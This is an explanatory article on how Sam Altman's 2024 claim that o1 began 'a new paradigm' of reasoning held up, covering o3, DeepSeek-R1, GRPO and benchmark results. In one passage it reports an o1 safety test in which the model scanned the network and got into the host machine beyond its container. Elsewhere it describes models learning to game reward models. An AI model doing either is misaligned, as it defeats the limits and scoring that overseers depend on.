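# Sam Altman's September 2024 forecast that o1 began "a new paradigm" of AI reasoning, and how it held up

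## September 2024: what Altman said and how o1 worked

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a language model that writes out a long stretch of working before it answers a question. It was an early version of o1, which OpenAI was still developing, and it came out with a smaller and cheaper model, o1-mini. Earlier models, including OpenAI's flagship GPT-4o, began their answers at once. In its product announcement OpenAI (2024) called the change "a new level of AI capability" and dropped the GPT name for the new series, "resetting the counter back to 1".

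Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the models that day in a few short posts on X, and Gizmodo quoted the main lines. Altman called the models the "beginning of a new paradigm: AI that can do general-purpose complex reasoning". He also conceded that o1 was "still flawed, still limited", and that it seemed "more impressive on first use" than it did after more time with it. "Paradigm" was evidently company language, since Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, used the word with Wired the same day, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI debuts the “o1” series, pushing the boundaries of AI reasoning* (2024).

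None of those lines includes a forecast of how fast anything would improve. Altman made that forecast six days later, on 18 September, in a conversation with the chief executive of the phone company T-Mobile at an investor event in San Francisco. Fortune (2024) reported from the event that T-Mobile was about to get access to the o1 models for a customer-service system, so Altman was speaking as a supplier to a new customer.

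The fullest quotations are in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT is upgrading itself*. Altman told the audience to think of o1 as "the GPT-2 stage of these new reasoning models", referring to the fairly weak language model OpenAI released in 2019. He said the new models would reach their equivalent of GPT-4 over the coming years. He added that "the improvement curve is very steep" and that within a few months models would solve things they could not solve that day. Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024) quotes him slightly differently, as saying o1 would "get a lot better" in the coming months "as we move from o1 preview to o1".

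Altman's promise about the coming months was fairly safe, because OpenAI had already tested a version of o1 that beat o1-preview by a wide margin and had published its scores on launch day. His comparison with GPT-2 was riskier. GPT-2 appeared in February 2019 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so reasoning models that improved at the same pace would reach the equivalent of GPT-4 in about October 2028. Altman himself gave no date, and no way to tell when a reasoning model had reached that level.

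He also made a forecast about agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. McKay's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path to Level Three AI* lists the five levels of OpenAI's scale for AI as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. Altman put o1 at the beginning of level two. Axios quoted him as saying that getting there from level one "took a while", but that the exciting thing about level two was that "it enables level three relatively quickly".

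An example of what he may have meant comes from OpenAI's safety tests, which Axios also described. In one security exercise, o1 had to break into a program in a container, an isolated compartment on a server. The container was not running. o1 scanned the network, gained access to the machine that hosted the containers, and used that access to get the information it needed.

### Pre-training, chain of thought and reinforcement learning

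A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. In pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjust the numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To produce an answer, the finished model picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

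o1 went through this stage like its predecessors. The safety report that OpenAI published for the o1 models describes pre-training on public web data, data from partners and datasets made in-house. Whatever was new about o1 therefore sat on top of the older method and did not replace it. The model as it stands before the new stage is the base model.

The new stage concerns the chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes while working towards an answer. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can do little computation on the product of 17 and 24 if it must give the answer in its very next token. If it first writes that 17 times 20 is 340 and that 17 times 4 is 68, it does more computation and can also read back the partial results. Users had known for a couple of years that adding "let's think step by step" to a question often improved the answer.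 The day after the launch, ARC Prize, an organisation that runs a reasoning test for AI, wrote that o1 applied the same idea in training as well as in use.

OpenAI did this by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries tasks, a program or a person scores its attempts, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For example, if three of a model's eight attempts at an equation end in the right answer, the adjustment makes the steps in those three more probable and the steps in the other five less probable. The developers repeat this over a great many problems. Pre-training teaches a model to imitate existing text, whereas under RL the model learns from its own attempts, so nobody needs to write out the ideal working.

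This is easiest when a program can score the output, for instance by comparing a final number with the known answer or by running code against tests. Researchers call such a score a verifiable reward, and there is no equivalent for essays.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the technical post that accompanied the launch, reports that through this training o1 learned to notice and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and try another approach when the current one was failing. OpenAI did not publish the training method. Its research lead, Jerry Tworek, said only that it involved "a completely new optimization algorithm" and a new dataset made for the purpose, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI Launches First Model With Reasoning Abilities*.

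### The two charts

The strongest argument for the word "paradigm" was a pair of charts in the technical post that plot o1's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics exam, against compute. One chart shows train-time compute, here the amount OpenAI used for reinforcement learning. The other shows test-time compute, the amount the finished model uses to answer, which grows with the length of its chain of thought. In both charts, accuracy rises steadily from left to right.

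The horizontal axes are logarithmic: each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. If C is the compute, the dots lie roughly along

accuracy ≈ a + b · log C

where a and b are constants. Going from 1 unit of compute to 10 adds about as many points as going from 10 to 100, which also means that each further gain costs more than the last. The line has to flatten somewhere, since accuracy cannot pass 100%.

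Developers had already invested a great deal of money on the basis of a similar relationship, in which more compute for pre-training produced a better model. Now they could also get better answers from a model they had finished training by spending more on compute each time it was used. A week after the launch, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2024) wrote that OpenAI seemed to have set up a phase of AI development in which companies would invest massively in training and then keep spending heavily whenever people used the model.

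Nobody outside OpenAI could work out how much o1 improved for a given increase in compute, because the charts' compute axes carry no numbers. The dots could span a factor of ten or of ten thousand. OpenAI wrote that the constraints on scaling its approach "differ substantially" from those on pre-training, but did not say what they were. The charts also cover only one exam, in a subject where answers are trivial to check. They are good evidence that the method was still working on competition mathematics in September 2024, but weak evidence for any broader claim.

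OpenAI also withheld the chains of thought, apart from a handful of examples in the post, and showed users a model-written summary instead. It wanted to monitor the raw text for signs of problems such as manipulation of the user, which meant it could not train the model to make that text presentable. It did not want to show users such unpolished text. It also listed "competitive advantage" as a reason, and rivals could have used the text to train their own models.

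Developers also had to leave room for the long hidden text. OpenAI recommended setting aside 25,000 tokens for reasoning, according to the newsletter article *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*. That is somewhat under 20,000 English words that the developer never sees. On launch day, the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024) that the models were not a simple step up from GPT-4o and brought "major trade-offs in terms of cost and performance".

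### The launch scores

OpenAI based its case on three tests. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a fifteen-question exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, and its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, written by specialists. Codeforces is a website that holds programming contests and gives each competitor a chess-style Elo rating. OpenAI simulated its contests and calculated the rating each model would have earned.

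| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt (%) | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 attempts (%) | 13.4 | 56.7 | 83.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, one attempt (%) | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| – physics questions | 59.5 | 89.4 | 92.8 |
| – chemistry questions | 40.2 | 59.9 | 64.7 |
| – biology questions | 61.6 | 65.9 | 69.2 |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
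| Codeforces percentile | 11 | 62 | 89 |

A score based on one attempt at each problem is called pass@1. Press reports mostly gave a different figure, 83%, which OpenAI got by having o1 answer each AIME question 64 times and taking the most common answer. This helps because correct attempts all give the same number, while wrong ones tend to vary. It is a legitimate way to use a model, but it takes 64 times as much computation, and a user who asked a question once got an answer from a single attempt.

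The model that people could use on 12 September was o1-preview, not o1, and it scored 44.6% with one attempt. The 83% score belonged to what OpenAI called "the next model update". OpenAI's product announcement made this easy to miss because it called the higher-scoring model only "the reasoning model", and Gizmodo mistakenly credited the 83% to o1-preview. Sources that day also gave four different scores for GPT-4o on the same exam: 9.3% in the technical post's table, 12% in its text, 13% in the product announcement and 14% in Gizmodo.

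OpenAI's claim that o1 placed among the top 500 students in the country rests on a score of 13.9 out of 15. To get that score, OpenAI generated 1,000 answers to each question and ranked them with a separately trained scoring function.

None of this makes the improvement doubtful. The rise from 9.3% to 44.6% with one attempt is very large for such a hard exam, and any subscriber could test it. OpenAI also recruited people with doctorates to take GPQA Diamond, and o1 was the first model to outscore them. OpenAI cautioned that this meant o1 was better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve, not that it was more capable than a PhD "in all respects".

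The improvement varied widely by subject. From GPT-4o to o1, scores rose 33 points in physics, 25 in chemistry and under 8 in biology. Physics questions at this level often require a long derivation, while biology questions depend more on knowing facts, and a longer chain of thought cannot supply a fact the model never learned. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, GPT-4o already scored 88.0%, and o1 reached 90.8%, slightly below o1-preview's 92.3%.

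OpenAI found a similar pattern when it showed its human trainers unlabelled answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o to open-ended requests and asked which they preferred. The trainers chose o1-preview by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but did not prefer it on some natural language tasks. OpenAI concluded that the model was "not well-suited for all use cases". In its product announcement, it said GPT-4o would be more capable "for many common cases" in the near term, partly because o1-preview could not yet browse the web or accept files and images.

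### First reactions

The mathematician Terence Tao tried o1 on research-level problems in the first few days. He found that it could reach a correct and well-written solution with a lot of hints, but that it did not come up with the key ideas and made some real mistakes. Tao likened the experience to advising a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student" and said previous models had been closer to an actually incompetent one (quoted in Willison, 2024). ARC Prize ran o1-preview on its own test of abstract puzzles, where the model scored only modestly, and asked why the scores were so far from its results on mathematics and programming.

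Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime prominent critic of language models, seized on Altman's concession. Marcus wrote that a system that impresses at first and disappoints with use was "almost exactly" what he had predicted of GPT-4 in December 2022, and that the head of OpenAI was now saying it too. His point is fair but limited. Altman had granted that o1 had flaws, which does not establish Marcus's larger thesis that language models will not lead to general intelligence.

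Marcus's stronger criticism, made in brackets, was that o1 appeared to depend heavily on synthetic data (training material generated by a model or another program), which may be easier to produce in some fields than in others. He was guessing, since OpenAI had not described the training in any detail, but the guess fits how RL works. In mathematics, a developer can generate a million attempts, let a program throw out the wrong ones, and train on the rest. Jim Fan of the chipmaker Nvidia described the same loop enthusiastically, according to TMTPost, saying that correct answers and the reasoning behind them become training data for the next round. No program can sort a million legal opinions or short stories that way. If Marcus was right, o1's gains would stay largely in fields where answers can be checked, and "general-purpose" was the wrong term.

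### Five claims to test

Altman's remarks on the two occasions contain five separate claims, and they could easily meet different fates.

1. The method would last. A paradigm is more than one good product. For this to hold, other developers would have to adopt reinforcement learning on long chains of thought, and it would have to go on paying off after the first easy gains.

2. The reasoning was general-purpose. On launch day the evidence for this was thin outside mathematics, programming and the more mathematical sciences. The thing to look for is improvement on work that no program can mark.

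3. The flaws were real and would continue. Strictly, Altman was describing o1 as it stood and said nothing about its successors. As a forecast, the claim is that later reasoning models would also look better in a first demonstration than in daily use.

4. Improvement would be rapid. Over months, the test is whether models began to solve problems that had defeated o1-preview. The comparison with GPT-2 covers several years and is harder to score, because it needs some measure on which a reasoning model's progress can stand beside the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

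5. Agents would follow "relatively quickly". Altman set no deadline, but he did name a cause: reasoning would be what made agents possible. Useful agents that owed little to reasoning training would count against him even if they arrived early.

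## December 2024 to spring 2025: o3 improves on o1 and DeepSeek-R1 reproduces the method

On 20 December 2024, fourteen weeks after o1-preview came out, OpenAI announced its next reasoning model, o3. Altman presented the o3 models as the start of the "next phase" of AI (Goldman, 2024). Over the previous month, people in the industry had worried that larger models and more data were bringing smaller gains. o3 provided some early evidence on whether reasoning training would have the same problem. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, saw no sign of it and wrote that "we have every reason to believe this trajectory will continue".

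Only safety researchers could apply to use o3 in December. Everyone else had to rely on OpenAI's charts, which Willison (2024) copied down in *Live blog* during the broadcast. o3 scored 96.7% on AIME 2024 and 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 83.3% and 78.0% for o1. The 83.3% matches o1's majority-vote score from September, so o3's 96.7% is probably a majority vote too and shouldn't be compared with single-attempt scores.

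o3's most startling result was on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that more than 60 mathematicians wrote for the research group Epoch AI. o3 solved 25.2% of them and earlier models about 2%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models*. OpenAI's funding of the benchmark became public the same day. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later said that OpenAI owned the 300 problems and had the solutions to all of them except a planned set of 50. Having the solutions doesn't mean OpenAI trained on them, but outsiders could not rule it out.

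The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored only about 10% when Epoch AI tested it, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. The gap has innocent explanations, since Epoch AI used a larger set of problems and the released model had less compute. Still, customers could never have expected a score of 25.2% from it.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

OpenAI's other headline result came from an outside tester. ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, created in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be to fill every closed blue outline with yellow. The solver must get every cell of the answer right. People find most of these puzzles easy, and specialist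 knowledge doesn't help.

Four years of larger language models had raised scores on ARC-AGI by only five points, from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported 18% for o1-preview. ARC Prize concluded that o1 had moved from memorising answers to memorising reasoning, and predicted that such systems would keep failing on problems that needed new reasoning on the spot.

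Three months later, ARC Prize had to revise that view. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports o3's scores on 100 hidden puzzles at two compute settings that OpenAI chose. o3 scored 75.7% with 6 attempts per puzzle, within the leaderboard's $10,000 cost limit, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts per puzzle, which took about 172 times as much compute.

The token counts in that test work out to about 56,000 per attempt in both settings, so the extra compute went into more attempts rather than longer chains of thought. It raised the score by 12 points, or roughly five points for every tenfold increase in compute. At the prices ARC Prize now uses, the cheaper setting cost $26 per puzzle and the more expensive one $4,560. The organisation had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

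The result is slightly less impressive for two reasons. First, OpenAI had trained this o3 on 75% of the public ARC-AGI training puzzles. The test puzzles were private, so o3 could not have memorised the answers, but the training had exposed it to the format, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. Second, other methods were already scoring well on the benchmark. A combination of low-compute entries to ARC Prize's own contest could score 81% on another hidden set of puzzles.

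Neither comes close to explaining the jump from 18% to 75.7%. Altman had said in September that within months models would solve problems they couldn't yet solve, and he was right about this kind of puzzle.

Chollet thought so too. In his account, an ordinary language model stores small programs learned from human text and answers a prompt by fetching and running one. In his view, o3 could also combine them into something new, which an ordinary model cannot do. He guessed that o3 searched through many possible chains of thought, used a second model to pick out the promising ones, and depended on reasoning examples labelled by human experts. He acknowledged that all of this was speculation.

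Chollet was equally firm that o3 was not artificial general intelligence (AGI), which ARC Prize defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. o3 still failed some very easy puzzles, even with the larger budget. He expected it to score under 30% on the next version of the test and a smart person to score over 95%. He would consider AGI to have arrived when nobody could devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

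The o3 that OpenAI released on 16 April 2025 was a different model from the December version. It could search the web, run code and work with images, and OpenAI (2025) wrote that it was still seeing gains after roughly ten times as much training compute. But the released model used less compute for each answer than the December version, had no direct training on ARC-AGI, and had extra tuning for chat. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. At high effort the model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few to rank. The 53% score was well above the 32% of o1's best setting, so the released o3 still improved on o1, though by much less than the December version had.

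| Model | Date of test | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | ARC-AGI-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | September 2024 | 5 | – | – |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 18 | – | – |
| o3, December version, 6 attempts | December 2024 | 75.7 | – | – |
| o3, December version, 1,024 attempts | December 2024 | 87.5 | – | – |
| o3, released version, medium effort | April 2025 | 53 | 2.9 | – |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 |
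| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100 |

Chollet was right at first that harder puzzles would challenge the models. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and the released version of o3 scored under 3%. By the end of that year, the best commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had reached 37.6%, according to ARC Prize (2025). ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July 2026.

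ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover both the goal and the rules. When Chollet (2026) introduced it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading AI systems scored below 1%. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own system for preserving its reasoning between moves. With that system, at its highest effort setting, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* does not call this AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike the real world. That is consistent with Chollet's criterion, but the third version of his test lasted only six months, compared with five years for the first.

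### DeepSeek-R1-Zero: reinforcement learning without worked examples

OpenAI had kept its training method secret, and it was unclear whether anyone else could do the same thing. In January 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, showed that another company could. It released a reasoning model called R1, described in a paper how the model was made, and let anyone download the weights (the model's adjustable numbers). Nature published a revised version of the paper that September.

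DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion weights, and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, set out the procedure in enough detail to follow. Leaving aside some engineering, one training step goes like this:

1. The training program takes 32 questions in mathematics, programming or logic and puts each into a short template, which asks for reasoning first and an answer afterwards.

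2. The model writes 16 separate attempts at each question. An attempt can run to 32,768 tokens, a limit that DeepSeek doubled late in training.

3. A program gives every attempt a verifiable reward for correctness and a separate score for keeping to the template.

4. The program compares the 16 scores for each question with one another and adjusts the model accordingly.

DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, which makes over five million attempts.

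The comparison in the last step gives the method its name, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). If r is an attempt's reward, its advantage A is

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. The advantage determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that attempt.

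A correct attempt counts for more when it is rare. If only one attempt in 16 is correct, its advantage is about +3.87. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, there is nothing to compare, so the model learns nothing about correctness from that question. The method therefore needs a base model that already sometimes answers hard questions correctly. DeepSeek's base model did, averaging 15.6% on AIME 2024 before any of this training.

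Two brakes stop the model from lurching after a few lucky attempts. For each attempt, training maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ)A) − βD

Here ρ is the probability of the attempt under the adjusted model divided by its probability before the adjustment, and clip(ρ) keeps that ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, for a constant ε. Once the ratio for a good attempt reaches 1 + ε, making the attempt even more likely brings no further gain. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and the constant β sets the penalty for drifting. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, so the model could still change a lot over the course of training.

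PPO, an older and widely used algorithm, trains a second network of about the same size as the model to predict the reward an unfinished answer will earn. This takes a lot of memory and computation, and the predictions are poor for long chains of thought, because the model may abandon its first idea halfway through. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead of a second network's predictions.

R1-Zero's single-attempt score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, while its answers grew steadily longer. Although it had not been told to check its work, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early on and rose sharply after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues call one passage in which the model rechecks its work an "aha moment". A plainer description is that attempts containing a check were correct more often,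 so training made checks more common.

Many accounts give a final score of 71.0%. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) records that this figure comes from the first version of the paper. The revised version and Nature Asia's summary give 77.9%. The most likely reason for the difference is a longer training run, since Guo and colleagues describe a jump in accuracy at step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the length limit. Oddly, both versions give 86.7% for majority voting.

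### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was unpleasant to use. It mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought, and it was poor at writing and general questions. DeepSeek made R1 by going back to the base model and adding four stages:

1. Cold start. DeepSeek collected correct R1-Zero solutions, had people and another model rewrite them in a readable, conversational style, and trained the base model to imitate a few thousand of them.

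2. Reinforcement learning on checkable questions, as for R1-Zero, with an extra reward for staying in one language.

3. Imitation again, on a much larger scale. The stage-two model wrote several solutions to each of a large set of problems, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added some 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, and trained on the lot.

4. Reinforcement learning on everything. Programs still scored the mathematics and code, while reward models (networks trained to predict which answer a judge would prefer) scored helpfulness and safety.

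The table gives the scores after each stage. IF-Eval measures how well a model follows precise instructions. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses open-ended requests and measures how often an AI judge prefers the model's answers.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
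| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 71.2 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| After stage 4 (R1) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

Training the model to imitate readable solutions lowered its AIME score by nearly 19 points, and reinforcement learning then recovered most of the loss. On GPQA Diamond, the finished R1 still scored below R1-Zero. The extra training stages mainly made the model easier for people to use.

DeepSeek used the reward models for only the last 400 steps of stage four. With longer training, the model learned to earn high rewards in ways that had little to do with good answers. In one run, the reward kept rising while the score on programming problems fell. Guo and colleagues conclude that scaling up this kind of training on tasks without a reliable score, such as writing, "remains an open challenge". Software engineering also lagged, because running the tests takes so long that DeepSeek had done little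 reinforcement learning on it. These limits support Marcus's suspicion in September that the gains would depend on how easily a program could produce and check the training data.

DeepSeek compared R1 with OpenAI's December 2024 version of o1. R1 roughly matched o1 in mathematics and contest programming, scoring 79.8% against 79.2% on AIME 2024 and reaching a Codeforces rating of 2,029 against 2,061. It trailed on knowledge, scoring 71.5% against 75.7% on GPQA Diamond and 30.1% against 47.0% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. DeepSeek had trouble getting access to o1 from mainland China and copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, so gaps of a point or less are not meaningful.

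The reinforcement learning was cheap. DeepSeek puts the whole process at 147,000 GPU hours, or $294,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour, excluding the pre-training of the base model. R1-Zero accounts for $202,000 of that and took a little over eight days to train on 512 chips. Unlike OpenAI's o1 charts, DeepSeek's figures give an actual amount of compute to compare with the rise in accuracy.

### Other developers

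Within six months of o1-preview's release, OpenAI's main rivals were all selling or testing reasoning models. Three other developers already had one in public testing when OpenAI announced o3, as Willison noted that day. DeepSeek had released a preview of R1 in November 2024, Alibaba had followed with QwQ later that month, and Google had released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in December. In February 2025, xAI added a reasoning mode to Grok 3, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could answer at once or reason at length first.

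R1 made reasoning models even easier for later developers to build. DeepSeek used R1's solutions to train smaller models from Alibaba and Meta, a technique called distillation, and gave those away too. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* reports that a 32-billion-weight model trained this way scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while one of the same size trained directly with reinforcement learning scored 47.0%. Small developers could therefore get better results by copying a stronger model's solutions, which was also easier than running the reinforcement learning themselves. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face told Gibney (2025), in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, that R1 had "kick-started a revolution", and by September 2025 researchers were also trying the method outside mathematics and code.

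### What R1 reveals about o1

R1-Zero shows that a strong base model, given hard questions with checkable answers and a great many attempts, can learn to produce long, self-correcting chains of thought and score in o1's range on competition mathematics. It did so without human-written reasoning, a second model to judge the steps or elaborate search, all three of which Chollet had supposed o3 relied on.

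One possible objection is that DeepSeek unintentionally had help from OpenAI. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the Nature version, DeepSeek acknowledges that some web pages in the base model's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but denies adding such text deliberately. DeepSeek also gives July 2024 as the cutoff for that data, two months before o1-preview became available, so the answers must have come from older models that did not reason like o1. They may have made the base model better at mathematics, but they can't have taught it o1's style of reasoning.

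R1 doesn't show whether OpenAI trained o1 the same way. The "completely new" algorithm Tworek mentioned doesn't sound like GRPO, which DeepSeek had published early in 2024. OpenAI may have used human-written reasoning, or scored individual steps as well as final answers. It has never said how much of o1's training used questions whose answers a program can check.

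## 2025: benchmark gains and the dispute over how general they were

The clearest year-on-year comparison comes from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for the world's best high-school students. Contestants get ten hours for six problems and may submit up to 50 programs for each. In 2024 the maximum score was 600 points, and a gold medal required about 360.

OpenAI entered that contest with o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra reinforcement learning on programming. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the company's own account, describes the help the model needed from its engineers, who split each problem into its scored subtasks and had the model write 10,000 programs for each one. Their software ran the programs on test inputs, grouped those that gave identical outputs, ranked the groups and submitted the 50 most promising programs.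 The entry scored 213 points and landed in the 49th percentile. Without that selection, 50 programs picked at random would have averaged 156 points.

OpenAI later gave the same problems to an early version of o3, again with 50 submissions each, and it scored 395.64. This time OpenAI had the model write about 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to produce. During training, o3 had developed its own way of checking its work. It often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, then compared its outputs with those of the fast one. The contest had already taken place, but o3's training data predated it, and OpenAI searched that data for the problems and did not find them.

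OpenAI reported a result in the 98th percentile at the 2025 IOI. That October, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached gold level on the same problems with gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. They returned to the earlier method of generating many solutions, then grouping and ranking them.

Models improved just as fast at mathematics. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems and earned 35 of 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal. It had the same time limits as the students and no tools or internet access, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025). Google DeepMind's system got the same score, which only 26 of the 630 contestants beat.

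The IMO result bears more on the "general-purpose" claim than the programming result does, because its answers are proofs. A one-line program can mark an AIME answer, but it can't mark a proof by comparing it with a reference answer. Two correct proofs of the same theorem may have hardly a sentence in common, and one false step can ruin a proof whose conclusion is true. Human experts can mark a few proofs (three former medallists graded OpenAI's) but not the millions of attempts that reinforcement learning uses. A second model can mark them, but the first may then learn to write proofs that only look sound, much as DeepSeek's model learned to exploit its reward models.

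Sheryl Hsu, one of the three OpenAI researchers on the project, told Scientific American that they had worked on grading outputs that aren't single answers. She said OpenAI was applying the techniques beyond mathematics, but did not describe them. Grading proofs goes beyond checking answers against a key, but only slightly, because mathematicians usually agree on whether a proof is correct. Her colleague Alex Wei made the same point by contrasting proofs with poetry.

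### Gains across benchmarks

In August 2025 Epoch AI tried to measure what reasoning training was worth. It asked how much more pre-training compute an ordinary model would have needed to match a reasoning model's score. To find out, it took a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fitted an S-shaped curve S(C) that predicts a benchmark score from pre-training compute C. It then found the compute C* at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, and divided by the compute C₀ of the model's ordinary counterpart:

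compute-equivalent gain = C* / C₀, where S(C*) = the reasoning model's score

OpenAI would have had to pre-train GPT-4o with an estimated nine times the compute to match o1's score on GPQA Diamond. Other pairs of models and two mathematics tests gave figures from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

Epoch AI acknowledged several weaknesses in this method. One is that reasoning models score higher partly because they write more before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking switched on, and in the Claude comparison longer thinking accounted for roughly half of the gain. Nobody outside the companies knows which ordinary model a reasoning model came from, the curves rested on few data points, and some models' training data may have included the test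 questions. The "roughly tenfold" estimate is best read as evidence of a large gain on these tests rather than as a precise figure.

The same study is more informative about how general the gains were. Reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on about 10% of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection, and gained more than five percentage points on most of the rest. The benchmarks where they did no better included one for creative writing and GeoBench, which tests whether a model can identify where a photograph was taken.

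The creative writing results fit the suspicion, which goes back to Marcus's first reaction to o1, that gains depend on easy automatic scoring. The GeoBench results fit it less well, because a program can readily measure how far a guess is from the right spot. Epoch AI suggests that models were limited there by their ability to interpret images, and that developers had put less effort into the task than into mathematics. The results on AidanBench, a test of open-ended creative answers, also fit poorly, because several reasoning models beat GPT-4.5, a larger ordinary model with a reputation for good writing.

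Scores also rose on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from actual software projects. In OpenAI's paper, o1-preview scored 8.1 points above GPT-4o, and an early o3 scored 22.8 points above the finished o1. However, tests decide the score on this benchmark too. Nearly all of this evidence has the same limitation, because people build benchmarks out of tasks with clear answers, and reasoning training works best on those tasks. Gains on 90% of benchmarks therefore do not show that the models improved at 90% of work.

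### Many attempts against one

A more technical objection concerns where the gains came from. Reinforcement learning might teach a model to solve new problems. Or it might only make the model produce, reliably, solutions that the base model already produced now and then. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two by giving both models many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

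pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Averaging this over all the problems in a test gives the model's pass@k score. Suppose a test has just two problems:

| | Problem 1, each attempt | Problem 2, each attempt | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 5% | 5% | 99.4% |
| Model B | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement-trained models solved more problems than their base models with one attempt at each, but the base models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. They compared models with 7 to 32 billion weights in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

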